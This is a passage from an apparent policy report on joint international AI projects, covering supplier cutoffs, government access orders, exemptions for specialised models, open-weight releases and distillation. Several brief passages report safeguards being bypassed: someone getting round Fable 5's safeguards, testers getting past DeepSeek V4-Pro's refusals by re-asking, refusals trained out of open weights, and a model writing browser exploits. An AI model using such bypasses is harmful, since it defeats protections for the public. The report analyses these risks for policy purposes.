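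Cursor had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's parent for $60 billion in stock because it wanted a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI used a contract clause that let it cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cut-off on 12 November and ruled out supplying new models before then. It argued that Musk's companies could not be trusted to respect OpenAI's terms, since Twitter had broken a contract and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service.

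OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds the Astra models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

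OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from the technology site TechCrunch, for example that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. If these guesses are right, Cursor owed its reprieve partly to having an owner with something to offer in return, and most application developers have no such owner.

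Cursor also had other suppliers. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* lists Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's own AI unit. Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would provide more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Developers could also have bought access directly from OpenAI at the standard price and used it in Cursor.

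The two disputes are good evidence that AI companies become reluctant to supply a customer once it belongs to a rival. An excluded frontier developer would be a rival from the start. The disputes are weaker evidence of how a sole supplier would behave, because Anthropic and OpenAI both knew the customer could go elsewhere. When Windsurf lost Claude, it could still offer Gemini, but it would have had no equivalent if Anthropic had been the only company at the frontier.

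### When governments decide who gets access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it disputed that the flaw was serious.

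Fable 5 came back on 30 June, 18 days later. The week before, the government had let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Developers that had built products on Fable 5 got no notice before it went offline, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls to stop foreign employees and affiliates from reaching such a model indirectly, for example through an internal tool. An application developer could therefore have to check the nationality of everyone who used its product.

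Some customers never get the full model. Anthropic at first released Mythos Preview only to a selected group, and later released Fable, a general version with the same underlying capabilities and stronger safeguards. Axios reported in September that OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. A security company outside such a group has a weaker tool than its competitors inside it, and can't buy the stronger one at any price. A joint project whose models were more dangerous than these would have more reason to choose its customers carefully.

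*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give different users different levels of access. It objects that outsiders don't know who sets the levels or by what criteria, and that those refused access have no clear way to challenge the decision. Its main example is a US executive order of June 2026, which provides for a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold. By contrast, the EU's AI Act publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models.

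RUSI is mostly concerned with AI companies that have to negotiate with Washington one at a time. It argues that a common standard would help them resist pressure, and that being named a trusted partner can be worth a lot commercially. Application developers would face the same problem with a joint project and would have less bargaining power. Each would have an incentive to accept bad terms privately in return for a place on the list of trusted partners.

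### Rules that could protect customers

Published prices would make it harder for the project to secretly favour some customers and would let developers plan. They wouldn't prevent a margin squeeze, since the project could publish both the $12 and the $16. The rules would also have to cover usage limits, speed and notice of changes, or the project could give customers less for the same published price.

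An equal-access duty would require the project to give outside developers the same model as its own applications team, on the same day and at the same price. That would end the advantage of early access, but the team could still undercut outside developers by selling at a loss. If it paid $12 for access and lost $1 on every sale, the access fee would stay within the project. The duty would therefore also need separate, audited accounts and a requirement that the applications team cover its costs. It couldn't give everyone every capability, because the project could still set security conditions, as long as its own team had to meet them too.

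Barring the project from selling applications would remove both its means and its motive for squeezing companies that build on its model. A partial precedent is Comsat, the American member of Intelsat, on which Forethought bases its proposed project. In 1966 the US communications regulator largely restricted Comsat to selling satellite capacity to telecommunications companies, so that it would not compete with them for customers. Belfield also intends the pilot phase of his partnership to work with AI companies rather than compete with them, though he proposes no rule to keep it that way.

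The ban would also have to cover the contractor. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of Forethought's possible contractors, already sell coding tools, and either might turn down a contract that required it to stop. The ban also wouldn't limit what the project charges for access. If the project charged developers $12, competition between them would bring the price of the finished product down to about $17, but if it raised the access price to $20, customers would pay about $25. Someone would have to regulate the access price, and the member governments would have a conflict of interest because they share the project's profits under Forethought's draft.

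An appeals body would help most with refusals and suspensions. It would have to work fast to be useful, since Windsurf had less than a week's warning and Fable 5's customers had none. It could order the project to keep supplying a customer while the appeal was being decided, unless the project showed an immediate danger. Some members would need security clearance to examine classified reasons. The body would also have to be independent of the project's board.

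Because formal standards take a long time to agree, RUSI suggests starting with just published criteria for what triggers a security review and what a trusted user has to do. This would cost little and would give an appeals body rules to apply. The most effective way to protect the developers' profits, though, would be to bar the project from offering its own applications and have an independent regulator oversee the access price. None of the joint-project proposals includes either measure.

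### Would applications pay for a former frontier laboratory?

Applications can be a large business. Cursor had annualised revenue of $2 billion when SpaceX announced their partnership, according to the investor and blogger Tunguz. But Cursor's $60 billion price was about a sixteenth of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May 2026. Part of Cursor's price may have reflected its contribution to training, since it had spent months training a model with SpaceX. A ban on frontier training would reduce that part of its value.

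Much of an application developer's revenue goes to its supplier. In the worked example, the project gets $12 of every $17 that a developer needs to charge. At the same ratio, Cursor would keep about $590 million of its $2 billion. That would pay for a lot of engineers, but it is only about half of what Abecassis and colleagues projected a single leading training run would cost in 2026. The ratio is invented, and Cursor's real one may be quite different.

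A former frontier laboratory would no longer have to pay for such runs, but it would still have other commitments from its earlier plans. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Clubic, which cites TechCrunch. Cursor's yearly revenue would cover about seven weeks of those payments. A laboratory with contracts like this would have to renegotiate them, sublet the capacity or find another use for it.

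One of Belfield's licences would provide that other use by letting the laboratory run the project's model on its own chips, fine-tune it and sell access across its home country. The laboratory could then remain a large company. If it could only buy access through a central API, it would need far fewer chips and staff, and would probably end up closer in size to Cursor than to Anthropic.

An excluded laboratory would have the most bargaining power at the start, when its own last model was still nearly as good as the project's and it could refuse to pay much for the difference. Each new project model would make that refusal less credible, so the laboratory would do well to sign a long contract early.

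## Which specialised AI developers could carry on?

An excluded company could train its own models for a single field, such as protein design, weather forecasting or driving, instead of building on the project's model. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to let narrow models "flourish", and Scher and colleagues would encourage research on drug discovery, new materials, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. But both proposals would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, and that limit would apply to protein models as well as chatbots. Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how a narrow model above the limit would get permission.

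### What the draft agreement exempts

Scher and colleagues deal with research and training in separate articles. Article VIII allows research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Article IV limits training runs, whatever the model is for, but lets the technical body make exceptions. It can authorise a run above 10^24 FLOP under its supervision, or presume approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Exceptions can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the body's director-general considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. A weather-forecasting company could therefore do its research freely, but to train a very large model it would need the body's authorisation and no veto from either country.

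Training runs above 10^22 FLOP must also use only approved techniques, which could cause trouble even for a company with no interest in general AI. For example, Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, has a new architecture. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that on very long sequences it trains up to three times as fast as the transformer, the usual design for language models. Inspectors would have to check whether the same technique made general-purpose models much cheaper to train, because Article VIII restricts research that does this.

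### Which models exceed the limit

The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, would need an exemption. Training it took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the preprint *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure for the smallest version, but that looks like a mistake. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (small units of data) processed. The smallest version has 1.4 billion weights, so one pass through the 771 billion training tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching the published figure would have taken about 165 passes, compared with between two and three for the largest version, which has 98 billion weights.

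The same formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the full version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion weights and processed 9.3 trillion tokens. This fits the claim in Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* that Evo 2 took about twice as much compute as ESM3. *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* says the first Evo had 7 billion weights and learned from 300 billion DNA letters, which implies about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates around 10^21 FLOP for smaller protein models.

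For some other models, the hardware the developers used gives an upper bound on training compute. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on 256 A100 chips for about 20 days. At their full rated speed, those chips could not have performed more than 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, GraphCast, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's own chips. The British company Wayve trained the main part of GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates driving video, on 64 A100s for 15 days. Robotaxi companies publish much less about their training, so their systems may be larger.

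| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | About 10^21 | No approval |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21 | No approval |
| Evo | Genomes | 1.3 × 10^22 | Approval |
| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2 × 10^22 | Perhaps approval |
| GAIA-1 (main part) | Driving | At most 2.6 × 10^22 | Perhaps approval |
| Evo 2, small version | Genomes | 10^23 | Approval |
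| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structures | At most 1.4 × 10^23 | Approval |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Exemption |
| Evo 2, full version | Genomes | 2.2 × 10^24 | Exemption |

Few specialised models would need an exemption today. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and the few with compute estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale could have kept ESM3 within the limit with a training run about 7 per cent shorter. Broad models are the most likely to hit the limit. Epoch AI finds that the leading protein language models, such as the ESM family, use about ten times as much compute as models built to predict one property, such as AlphaFold. Most developers would worry more about the approval rules and having to train at a supervised site than about the limit. Asimov Press reports that Evo 2 was trained on 2,000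 H100s, far more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unsupervised.

### How to define "specialised"

A regulator could classify models by their training data. The US executive order of 2023 did this for biology, though to restrict such models, not exempt them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers had to report training above 10^23 FLOP if the data were mainly biological sequences, while the threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. Training data are a poor guide when a model has had more than one round of training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) mostly on program code, but it started from a general language model and can still hold a conversation, so a regulator that looked only at the code would wrongly class it as specialised. If the regulator counted the earlier data too, it would wrongly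 class OpenVLA (2024) as general, because this model for controlling robot arms started from Meta's language model Llama 2.

Counting a model's tasks doesn't work much better. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify whether tasks within one field count. ESM3 can design new proteins, predict their shapes and label their functions, which could make it general-purpose even though it works only on proteins. A coding model has only one task, but that task is a large part of AI research, which Forethought's draft treaty is meant to keep inside the project.

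The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models for chess or weather are out of scope. The Commission had to add an exception for models that can only do something narrow with language, such as singing lyrics. Because ESM3 produces proteins, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that its developer escapes the EU AI Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks. Yet the Act lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk.

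Compute is easier to measure, but that standard would allow GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 general language model, which was trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and ban Evo 2. Testing the finished model would avoid this, though Hausenloy and colleagues object that it may come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear during training. A test can also miss what a model could easily learn. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and found that its scores did not predict how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* later found that further training, or reading the model's internal signals, recovered some of this ability.

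No single definition of specialised AI works, but a combination of criteria might. A regulator could exempt a named model for a named use, check where its weights came from, and test whether it can write software or follow general instructions. The developer would have to apply again before retraining the model for something else. This would be slow, but few models are large enough to need an exemption.

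### Dependence on general-purpose models

Some specialised developers can't easily do without a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics (2025) on Gemini 2.0, so that the robot could use what Gemini had already learned about language and images. DeepSeekMath (2024) started as a coding model, which had started as a general language model. If the project alone could train better general-purpose models, companies in these fields would eventually have to ask it for access and accept its terms.

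Specialised developers could postpone this by adapting models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose capping such post-training at 10^23 FLOP. OpenVLA's developers used 21,500 A100-hours, or at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the cap. But Alibaba trained the largest Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32.5 billion weights, on another 5.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times the cap. A small robotics company could therefore keep building on an old model for some years, while a coding company would soon want the project's model.

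The problem is much smaller in biology. Only 253 of the models in Epoch AI's database, about one in five, are adaptations of an existing model, and the most common starting point is ESM-2, another protein model. General-purpose models could still overtake the specialised ones. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announcement claims that generalist models are beating specialists in many fields, though the company was promoting its own large model. Epoch AI thinks progress in biology depends more on good data than on compute. If so, a company with its own laboratory results could stay ahead of the project's model in its speciality, at least until it sold those results to the project.

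### Narrow models can be dangerous too

An exemption for specialised AI could cover some of the models that governments have most reason to worry about. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles, such as getting materials and a laboratory. They also cite researchers who think current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real risk. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes the risks from Evo 2 as not negligible, but its abilities as still limited and hard to exploit.

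Few developers take precautions. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 1.4 per cent of the biology models that aren't large language models, compared with 95 per cent of frontier language models. Many of the models without them may be harmless, but a government that exempted the whole field couldn't rely on developers' existing habits.

A defender of the exemptions could reply that a joint project is meant to control general AI, and that ordinary biosecurity law can deal with specialised biology models. Banning these models would also remove some protection, because they have defensive uses. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an ESM model to spot dangerous coronavirus variants, and EvolutionaryScale says the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026)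 investigates whether Evo 2 can help screen DNA for biological threats.

The reply is reasonable as long as the biosecurity rules exist. Governments can judge partly from a model's generality whether it could rival the project or help automate AI research, but they can learn very little from it about whether someone could use the model to cause an epidemic. They need a separate way to assess that risk, and a compute threshold won't provide one, since Epoch AI expects compute to matter even less for the abilities most open to misuse. Rules on access to hazardous data and models would address the risk more directly, and they would have to cover small models that need no approval under the draft agreement.

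### Which companies could convert

Companies that already specialise, such as Wayve, wouldn't have to convert. Among the frontier developers, Google is in the best position to do so. It has AlphaFold and weather models, and its parent company, Alphabet, also owns the robotaxi company Waymo and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. If Google lost the project's contract, it could move researchers into businesses that already have data and customers.

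OpenAI and Anthropic would find it much harder to carry on, because they mostly sell general-purpose models. Coding is their most obvious speciality, but also where they would depend most on the project. They could move into drug discovery or robotics, but would need partners with laboratories, patient data or fleets of machines. They might also have American and Chinese auditors permanently on site, which the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests for organisations that used to do AI research.

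Specialised training would also leave most of their chips idle. A company with the 290,000 H100s needed for a 10^27 FLOP run could, in theory, repeat all of Evo 2's training in about five hours. Demand for larger runs may not grow quickly either. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that biological models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. A laboratory that pays more than a billion dollars a month for computing capacity could not cover that by selling protein models, especially when some of the best ones are free. The Arc Institute gives away Evo 2, and its *Evo 2* retrospective reports more than 100,000 downloads.

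The joint project might become another competitor for specialised developers. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first products to be narrow scientific systems, such as an extension of AlphaFold, and propose sharing the benefits with all member states. That would be good for patients, but a company selling a similar system would have to compete with one its customers might get for almost nothing.

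Individual teams could convert more easily than whole companies. The founders of EvolutionaryScale developed the earlier ESM models at Meta, then left to start the company. It released ESM3 in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the team had joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. A few dozen researchers from an excluded laboratory could follow the same route, though they might also need philanthropic funding.

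## Could excluded companies keep releasing open-weight models?

Instead of selling access to its model, an excluded developer could release it as an open-weight model by publishing the weights, which would let anyone download, run and modify it. The joint-project proposals barely address such releases. MAGIC's call for "nonproliferation" would presumably forbid them, but Forethought's draft treaty has no rule against them, so a company that stayed below the 10^27 FLOP threshold could presumably publish whatever it trained.

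### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that sells access through an API can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private computers. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but the Beijing company Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. Miotti's treaty would make it illegal to possess such a model, but no government knows who has a copy.

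Safeguards built into an open-weight model offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can often train it to stop refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past this without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

Further training can also add abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Outsiders with enough chips and skill could do the same kind of post-training on weights that someone else had published.

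They could also connect the model to other software and let it work longer on each problem. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes a test in which GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, was given a budget of 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of a human expert's work. Some of that gain may come from having a second try. OpenAI can limit how much its customers use a closed model, but nobody can limit how long people run an open one on their own chips.

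Not everyone who can download a large model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Even the compressed version would not fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. It would fit on 16 of Nvidia's H200s, which have the same computing capacity but more memory. Smaller models need much less memory, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

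### How far open models trailed in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones, on average, between January and late May 2026. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. This test is lenient because Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model only has to score higher in 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

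Epoch warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 4.4 months, from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

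AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these simulations as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not at the frontier in hacking even when new, so seven months understates DeepSeek's lag.

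The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. But the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will make similar ones. In October, Epoch AI's hacking index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test.

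By December 2026, companies in China, the United States and France had all released strong open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of the test (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do real users' tasks, K3.1 Pro was the best open model but thirteenth overall.

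The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. When announcing it, Amazon (2026) published results from a public coding benchmark, DeepSWE, and from private tasks drawn from its own businesses:

| Model | Developer and country | Weights | DeepSWE (%) | Amazon's private tasks (%) |
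|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, United States | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats both closed models on the public test but scores more than 20 points below them on the private one. Amazon's choice of tasks may favour Ergo, but the pattern fits Epoch's warning about public benchmarks.

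The lag estimates all give the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, which may differ from the time open developers will need to match today's best closed models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model 3.4 months older but was nine points behind Claude Fable 5 on the same index. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open developers took much longer, more than a year, to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

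### Would the lag stay short?

Open developers keep up partly because they can afford large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited both. Forethought's threshold would have left DeepSeek free to use a hundred times more compute than it did, if it could get the chips. Belfield's queue for new chips would gradually reduce that freedom.

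Open developers learn from published research and from hiring people who have worked at other laboratories. A secretive joint project would cut off much of this, because its staff would publish less and it would probably try to stop them from taking its methods to a new employer. Open developers could still learn from one another, but they would miss whatever the project discovered.

Excluded developers could also use distillation, which means training their models on a closed model's outputs. They could distill the project's best model only if the project let outsiders use it, such as through a paid API. A monopolist would also have less reason to release models quickly, so outsiders might seem to be keeping up with the project's public models while falling further behind its internal ones.

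Today's lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models would trail the frontier when a joint project began. If one had begun in December 2026, people would already have had copies of models roughly four to seven months behind the frontier. The project would then change most of the conditions that produced this lag, so today's figure is a poor guide to later ones. The lag would probably grow, and faster under MAGIC than under Forethought's design, but none of the proposals includes an estimate of how much.

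### Four possible rules for release

The simplest rule would let companies publish any model trained below a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would allow OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Epoch estimates took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but none of the recent leading open models for which Epoch has a figure. The rule would be easy to apply, but if regulators counted only the original training run, it could miss a dangerous improvement made afterward. They would treat GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, for example, because the two share a base model.

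Testing before release could tell them apart. The testers would have to attack the model as a hostile user would, by training away its refusals and trying to restore skills the developer left out. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. Further training might reverse this modest reduction.

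The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models need such reviews more, because a developer can still correct a closed model after a test has missed something but can't correct copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

A ban on releasing models above a fixed capability level would need the same tests, but it would tell companies in advance what they could not publish. Forethought's draft treaty requires the project's own models to be "secure", which includes being realistically impossible to alter into unsafe ones. If governments applied that standard to outsiders, they would have to prohibit the release of any model with dangerous abilities, even if it reliably refused to use them. Governments would also need to revise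 the level regularly. Once a company in a non-member state had published a model as capable as the banned ones, members' companies would lose business under the ban, but it would no longer prevent anyone from getting those capabilities.

The project could also publish its own older models after a delay. AISI regards the current lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The project could choose how long that period lasts. If it released every model after 18 months, its lead over anyone able to run them would be at most 18 months. Forethought's draft allows such releases but sets no schedule. Excluded companies might dislike regular releases, because they would have to compete with free models that had cost far more to train than their own.

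Testing is the most useful of these rules. Models below a low threshold should be free to release without it, to spare small developers the expense. Delayed release could be added, provided the older models passed the same tests.

### A check on the monopoly, or a gift to attackers

Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, says it exists because one company tried to control access to the web, and it defends open models on the grounds that the same thing is now happening in AI. Open models would give the project's customers an alternative if it raised prices or cut them off. AISI calculated that, at list prices, tasks both models solved every time cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with the open-weight GLM-5.2. An application developer that could do its work with the cheaper model would have much less to fear from a margin squeeze, and could keep using the model for as long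 as it liked.

Defenders of a joint project can reply that they want a monopoly, at least for a while. Forethought argues that a project without close competitors could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, prohibit some uses of AI and protect its weights more easily. Strong open models would leave less time for such a pause. Forethought also worries about concentrated power, but would limit that power from inside the project by giving each founding member part of the encrypted weights and access to kill switches in the data centres.

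Those controls would protect the founding governments from one another, but they wouldn't help overcharged customers or countries outside the project. Open models would help both, so they remain valuable as a commercial check. They would be a weak political check, because a model a year or two behind could hardly restrain a government with a far more capable one.

The case against openness is that it also helps attackers. Papadatos, of SaferAI, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. The Firefox result supports him, because the attacks worked while users were waiting for the fix.

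Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and he says that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A joint project could instead give defenders early access to its closed models, which would be stronger. But it would have to decide who counted as a defender, and any company or country it turned down would still need an open model. Delangue's argument works best for software, where defenders can fix the flaws they find, and less well for biological weapons, where they have no comparable way to protect a whole population.

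When it is unclear whether a model is safe, governments should block its release. A government that wrongly blocks a safe model can allow its release a few months later, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one. If a model passes a demanding safety test, the benefits of competition are a good reason to allow its release.

### How to earn money from a free model

An excluded company that published the weights of its last frontier model might keep developers using its software and limit what the project's contractor could charge. If it expected a ban on releases, it would also have a reason to publish beforehand, and no later agreement could reverse that. Governments that wanted to prevent this would need to ban releases temporarily while they were still negotiating.

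A company can give away a model and charge for hosting it, as Amazon does with Ergo. Anyone can run Ergo on their own hardware, but Amazon also hosts it for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The hosted version runs on Amazon's own chips, so Ergo creates demand for both the company's data centres and its chips.

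Moonshot relies more on its licence. It sells API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Other companies may host the model too, but Metro Libre reports that those with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering it as a service. This gives Moonshot a way to charge its largest resellers.

A company's nationality can also help its sales. Amazon told CNBC that customers wanted American open models because they were uncertain about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign ones. In November 2026, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place. If governments followed such advice, an excluded American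 company would have less competition at home.

It is less clear whether the income would last. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports that paid token use on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, rose 44-fold between January and November 2026. Spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83 per cent. These figures include closed models. The article also cites the analyst Wei Sun, who thinks open models may bring companies cloud and hardware business but considers lasting revenue uncertain.

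Google could copy Amazon, because it has its own cloud business and designs its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, would be giving away their main product. Any cloud company could then host their models without having paid to train them, and probably charge less. A licence like Moonshot's would recover some of the lost income, but only from companies that a court could force to pay.

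## Could outside developers copy the project's models by distillation?

Any customer of the project's model could use the text it produced to train a model of their own. This is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. An excluded developer could do the same with the project's model, and so gain some of the abilities of a model that it could no longer legally train from scratch.

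### What the student learns from

In the original method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The loss is 1.18, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who gave the method its name in 2015, also flattened both sets of probabilities during training so that the less likely tokens counted for more.

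To train on a teacher model's full output probabilities, a developer needs the model's weights or an API that returns those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial APIs don't return enough information. The project's API probably wouldn't either. But any company that held the weights under one of Belfield's licences could use the method, and anyone could if the project published the weights of its older models.

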